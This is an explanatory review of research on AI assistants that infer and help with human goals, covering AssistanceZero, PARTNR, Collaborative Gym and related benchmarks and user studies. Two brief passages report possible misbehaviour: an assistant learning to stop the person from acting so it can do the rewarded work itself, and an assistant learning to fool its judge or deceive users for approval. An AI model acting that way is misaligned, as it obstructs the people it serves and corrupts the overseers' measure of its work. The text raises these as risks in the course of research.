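PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the first Overcooked experiment, did poorly here. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version of PPO received a reward only for its own actions and extra encouragement to place correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may learn to stop the person from acting so that it can do the rewarded work itself.

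Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. These simulations require the result and reward of each move, but in an assistance game both depend on things the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network to predict, from the history of the game, the person's next action and the type of block at each position in the finished house. The network also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward.

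To choose an action, the assistant runs many short simulations:

1. It picks an action that has done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans: R̂ = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p̂(θ | h), where p̂ is the predicted probability of each plan.
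4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, then uses the estimated future reward to update the value of every action on the way there.

For example, if the network gives a 70 percent probability to a wooden block at some position, placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. After each set of practice games, the network learns from the actual plans and from what the simulated person did.

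The table gives results for 1,000 test games with houses the assistants had not seen in training. The simulated person is a policy trained by behaviour cloning. "Human actions" is the number of blocks this simulated person placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
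| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took 21 percent fewer actions and the pair finished more of the house. The results were about the same when the researchers turned off the simulations during the test and used only the network's suggested actions, so AssistanceZero's lead over PPO comes from better training rather than from extra computation during the test. An assistant without memory contributed nothing.

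### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated partner may misread real people. To find a realistic human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player who couldn't see the plan helped them. The researchers then compared eight human models, four of which appear in the table. Cross-entropy, the quantity behaviour cloning minimises, is lower when the model predicts people's actions better.

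| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models learned only from the reward. They built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The behaviour-cloned model predicted actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors added up. The piKL model searches for useful actions but favours those that are likely under the behaviour-cloned policy. It predicted people's actions almost as well as the behaviour-cloned model and built at nearly human speed.

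The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. The same problem appeared in Overcooked, where agents that had learned to expect an efficient partner did badly with the human proxy. However, most of the tests of the eight assistants used models built from the same 18 recordings, so they can't show how an assistant would do with people who build differently.

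### The study with 16 people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero, now trained with a piKL model, with two assistants that imitate people. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, and it acted only when it was confident. They liken it to GitHub Copilot, which completes a programmer's code. They made the second by training the first further to imitate the experienced helper from the recordings, much as chatbot developers train a model on answers written by people.

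In simulation, the piKL builder needed 245 actions working alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero. The second assistant may have done badly because it had only nine recordings of the experienced helper to learn from. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because it would require people to judge single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are movements. Their results therefore don't show that assistance games produce better assistants than the full method used for chatbots.

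In the human study, each of 16 people built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the second imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers did not tell participants which helper they had, and measured effort as the number of blocks a person placed or broke divided by the number the same person needed alone. For example, someone who places or breaks 200 blocks alone and 150 with help scores 0.75.

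AssistanceZero significantly reduced this number (p < .05 in a one-sided test). Laidlaw and colleagues chart the reduction but give no figure for it in the text. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. With so few participants, the 90 percent confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, but the gap between the two AI assistants is much larger. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For instance, after a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break other wrong blocks itself.

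The measure of effort counts the blocks a person breaks to correct the assistant, but not the time spent walking around or checking its work. A person could therefore place fewer blocks and still find the job more tiring.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They argue that such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear and less reason to deceive the user, because its reward would depend on completing the task rather than on the user's approval. But the assistant could still learn to fool the judge. Hidden tests would reduce this risk for programming tasks, but few other tasks can be tested so precisely.

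### Learning the goal from a demonstration or from words

In the building game, the assistant has to infer the goal while it helps. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) separates the two steps. The assistant first watches a human-like agent complete a household task once and works out the agent's goal. It then helps the agent reach the same goal in an unfamiliar home as fast as possible. The researchers also tested assistants with real people, using objective measures and participants' ratings.

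*NOPA* (2023) presents an online version of the challenge that has no demonstration. The assistant therefore has to choose between guessing the goal and waiting, which it doesn't have to do when it has correctly inferred the goal from a demonstration. Goals come from five types of task, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge, and specify how many of each object should go where. When someone carries one plate to the table, the assistant can guess that they are setting it but not for how many people. The main measure is speedup, which is how much faster the main agent reaches the goal with help. The researchers measured it on the same ten test tasks when a program controlled the main agent and when human players did.

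People can also say what they want. In IGLU, a competition held at NeurIPS in 2021, agents build a structure of blocks from a dialogue that describes it. An agent can learn a plan much faster from words than from watching someone build, but it may misunderstand the words. If a person says "put a red block next to the tower", the agent has to either decide which side they mean or ask. The difficulty is then more in understanding language than in inferring a goal from actions.

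*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests how much it helps to see a partner's actions as well as talk to them. Forty people each worked with an AI system, one partner as the Helper and the other as the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper could see the Worker's area and check whether the Worker had understood.

### Household tasks with a shared instruction

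In *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a person and a robot both receive the goal as an instruction, such as "Let's move all dirty plates to the sink", and carry it out together in a simulated home. They usually have to search for the objects, and some tasks require steps to be done in a certain order or include an action the robot can't do, such as washing dishes. The robot has to work out what its partner is doing, but it doesn't have to infer the goal.

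The benchmark has 100,000 tasks in 60 homes. A language model wrote the instructions and the programs that check whether a team has carried them out. Writing the checks was difficult, even for these fairly concrete tasks. For example, if the instruction mentions "the shelf" and the room has two, the program has to accept either. Only half of the programs were correct at first. The researchers raised the share to 92 percent by giving the model a similar example that a person had corrected. People then checked all the tasks used for testing.

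Chang and colleagues recruited 129 people to do tasks alone, with a robot controlled by another person, or with a robot controlled by a language model. The language model was either a large version of Llama 3.1 that only received instructions or a small version that they had trained on successful attempts.

| Team | Tasks completed | Simulation steps | Subtasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
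| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and small model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

Two people finished 22 percent faster than one person alone. A person working with the small model took 13 percent longer than a person alone, and a person working with the large model took 40 percent longer. The small model probably did better partly because it produces each decision 8.6 times as fast as the large one. Completion rates were high mostly because people were able to work around the robot's mistakes.

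The paper compares a 93 percent success rate for people with 30 percent for language models. The 30 percent comes from a pair of simulated partners whose robot had to recognise objects from camera images and carry out movements it had learned. A similar pair completed 73 percent of the tasks when the simulator supplied perfect perception and movement, so 73 percent is the fairer baseline for measuring recent progress. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) also used perfect perception and movement, and its best pair, controlled by DeepSeek V3.2, completed 83.6 percent. The language model controlled both the simulated human and the robot, so this result doesn't show how well the robot would work with a real person.

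The same study tested what a robot needs to know about its partner. When each robot could see what the other was doing in the same room, the share of unnecessary actions by DeepSeek fell from 38 to 28 percent. But when the researchers told the models to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons. DeepSeek's success rate without any shared information dropped from 82.3 to 75.2 percent. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that a model may leave a job undone because it expects its partner to do it.

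AssistanceZero also predicts its partner's actions and relies on those predictions to plan. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but how the agents use predictions may explain why their results differ. AssistanceZero learns to predict from thousands of practice games and weighs many possible partner actions by their probability. The language models had no such practice and wrote a single guess. In the wall example, that would mean treating a 60 percent chance of a window as a certainty.

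### Preferences that the user has not mentioned

An instruction rarely contains everything a person wants. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a user and an AI agent plan a trip, analyse a data table or write a paper's related-work section. They share an editor, and either can change the document or send a message at any time. In simulated tests, a language model plays the user and receives preferences and knowledge that the agent can learn only by asking or reading the user's messages. In tests with people, users bring their own needs and opinions.

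For the human tests, Shao and colleagues recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the results. The participants completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with an agent based on GPT-4o. They compared the joint result with what a similar agent produced alone from the same request, and rated their satisfaction with the collaboration.

| Task | Joint result preferred | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
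|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 86% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 |
| Related-work section | 66% | 3.06 |

The agent and user delivered a result in every session with a real user, but with simulated users they often ran out of steps. Shao and colleagues scored quality only for finished work, which makes collaboration in simulation look better than it was. For travel plans, GPT-4o working alone delivered 87 percent of the time with an average quality of 0.591, while the collaborative agent delivered 74 percent of the time with an average quality of 0.667. If an undelivered plan counts as 0, the averages are 0.52 alone and 0.49 together. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaboration still scores higher by this measure, 0.64 to 0.57.

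The researchers found communication failures in 65 percent of the sessions with people, such as the agent not telling the user what it was doing or that it had finished. The agent also often ignored what had happened earlier in the session. These agents used models from 2024, so the rates probably overstate how often current systems fail. The comparison with an agent working alone remains useful for newer models, because a better model may also need less help.

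### Finished work, saved effort or satisfaction

The PARTNR study shows why the completion rate alone is a poor measure of assistance. People completed 93 percent of the tasks by themselves and 92 percent with a robot run by the small model. The robot took over about a quarter of the subtasks, but the job took 13 percent more steps. On an average task, which has 4.7 conditions to satisfy, the robot took over a little more than one condition and added about 400 steps.

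Which measure matters depends on what the person wants from the robot. Someone who finds it hard to carry things may accept a longer wait if the robot does a quarter of the carrying, while someone in a hurry would do better alone. A robot can also do most of the work and still leave its partner busy. In the simulations by Szlatincsán and colleagues, the robot always completed more than half of the subtasks, but it usually finished first and the simulated human went on working alone. Only the human could do many of the remaining jobs, such as washing a dish after the robot had moved it.

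*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that can ask for help, offer to split a job or explain that it can't do something. An explicit setting determines how it weighs human effort against its own. The researchers tested it with 18 people on household tasks. Such a setting is useful only if the measure of effort matches how people experience it. PARTNR's measure doesn't distinguish the steps a person spends searching for a cup from the steps they spend waiting for the robot to move.

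Users can also be less than satisfied with a collaboration that produces better work. In Collaborative Gym, users preferred the joint related-work section to the agent's own version 66 percent of the time, yet their average satisfaction with the collaboration was 3.06, which is almost neutral. They often had strong opinions about how to organise the papers and had to guide the agent step by step. The better text may not have been worth the extra effort. We can't tell from the study, because users did not say whether they would rather have taken the agent's own draft and saved the time they spent on the joint one.

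Users can be more satisfied even when the work hardly improves. Shao and colleagues had 20 professional travel planners use the same agent in two ways, once taking turns with it and once free to act at any time. Plan quality was similar, at 0.81 and 0.84, but average satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 when the planners could act at any time, and 70 percent of them preferred working that way.
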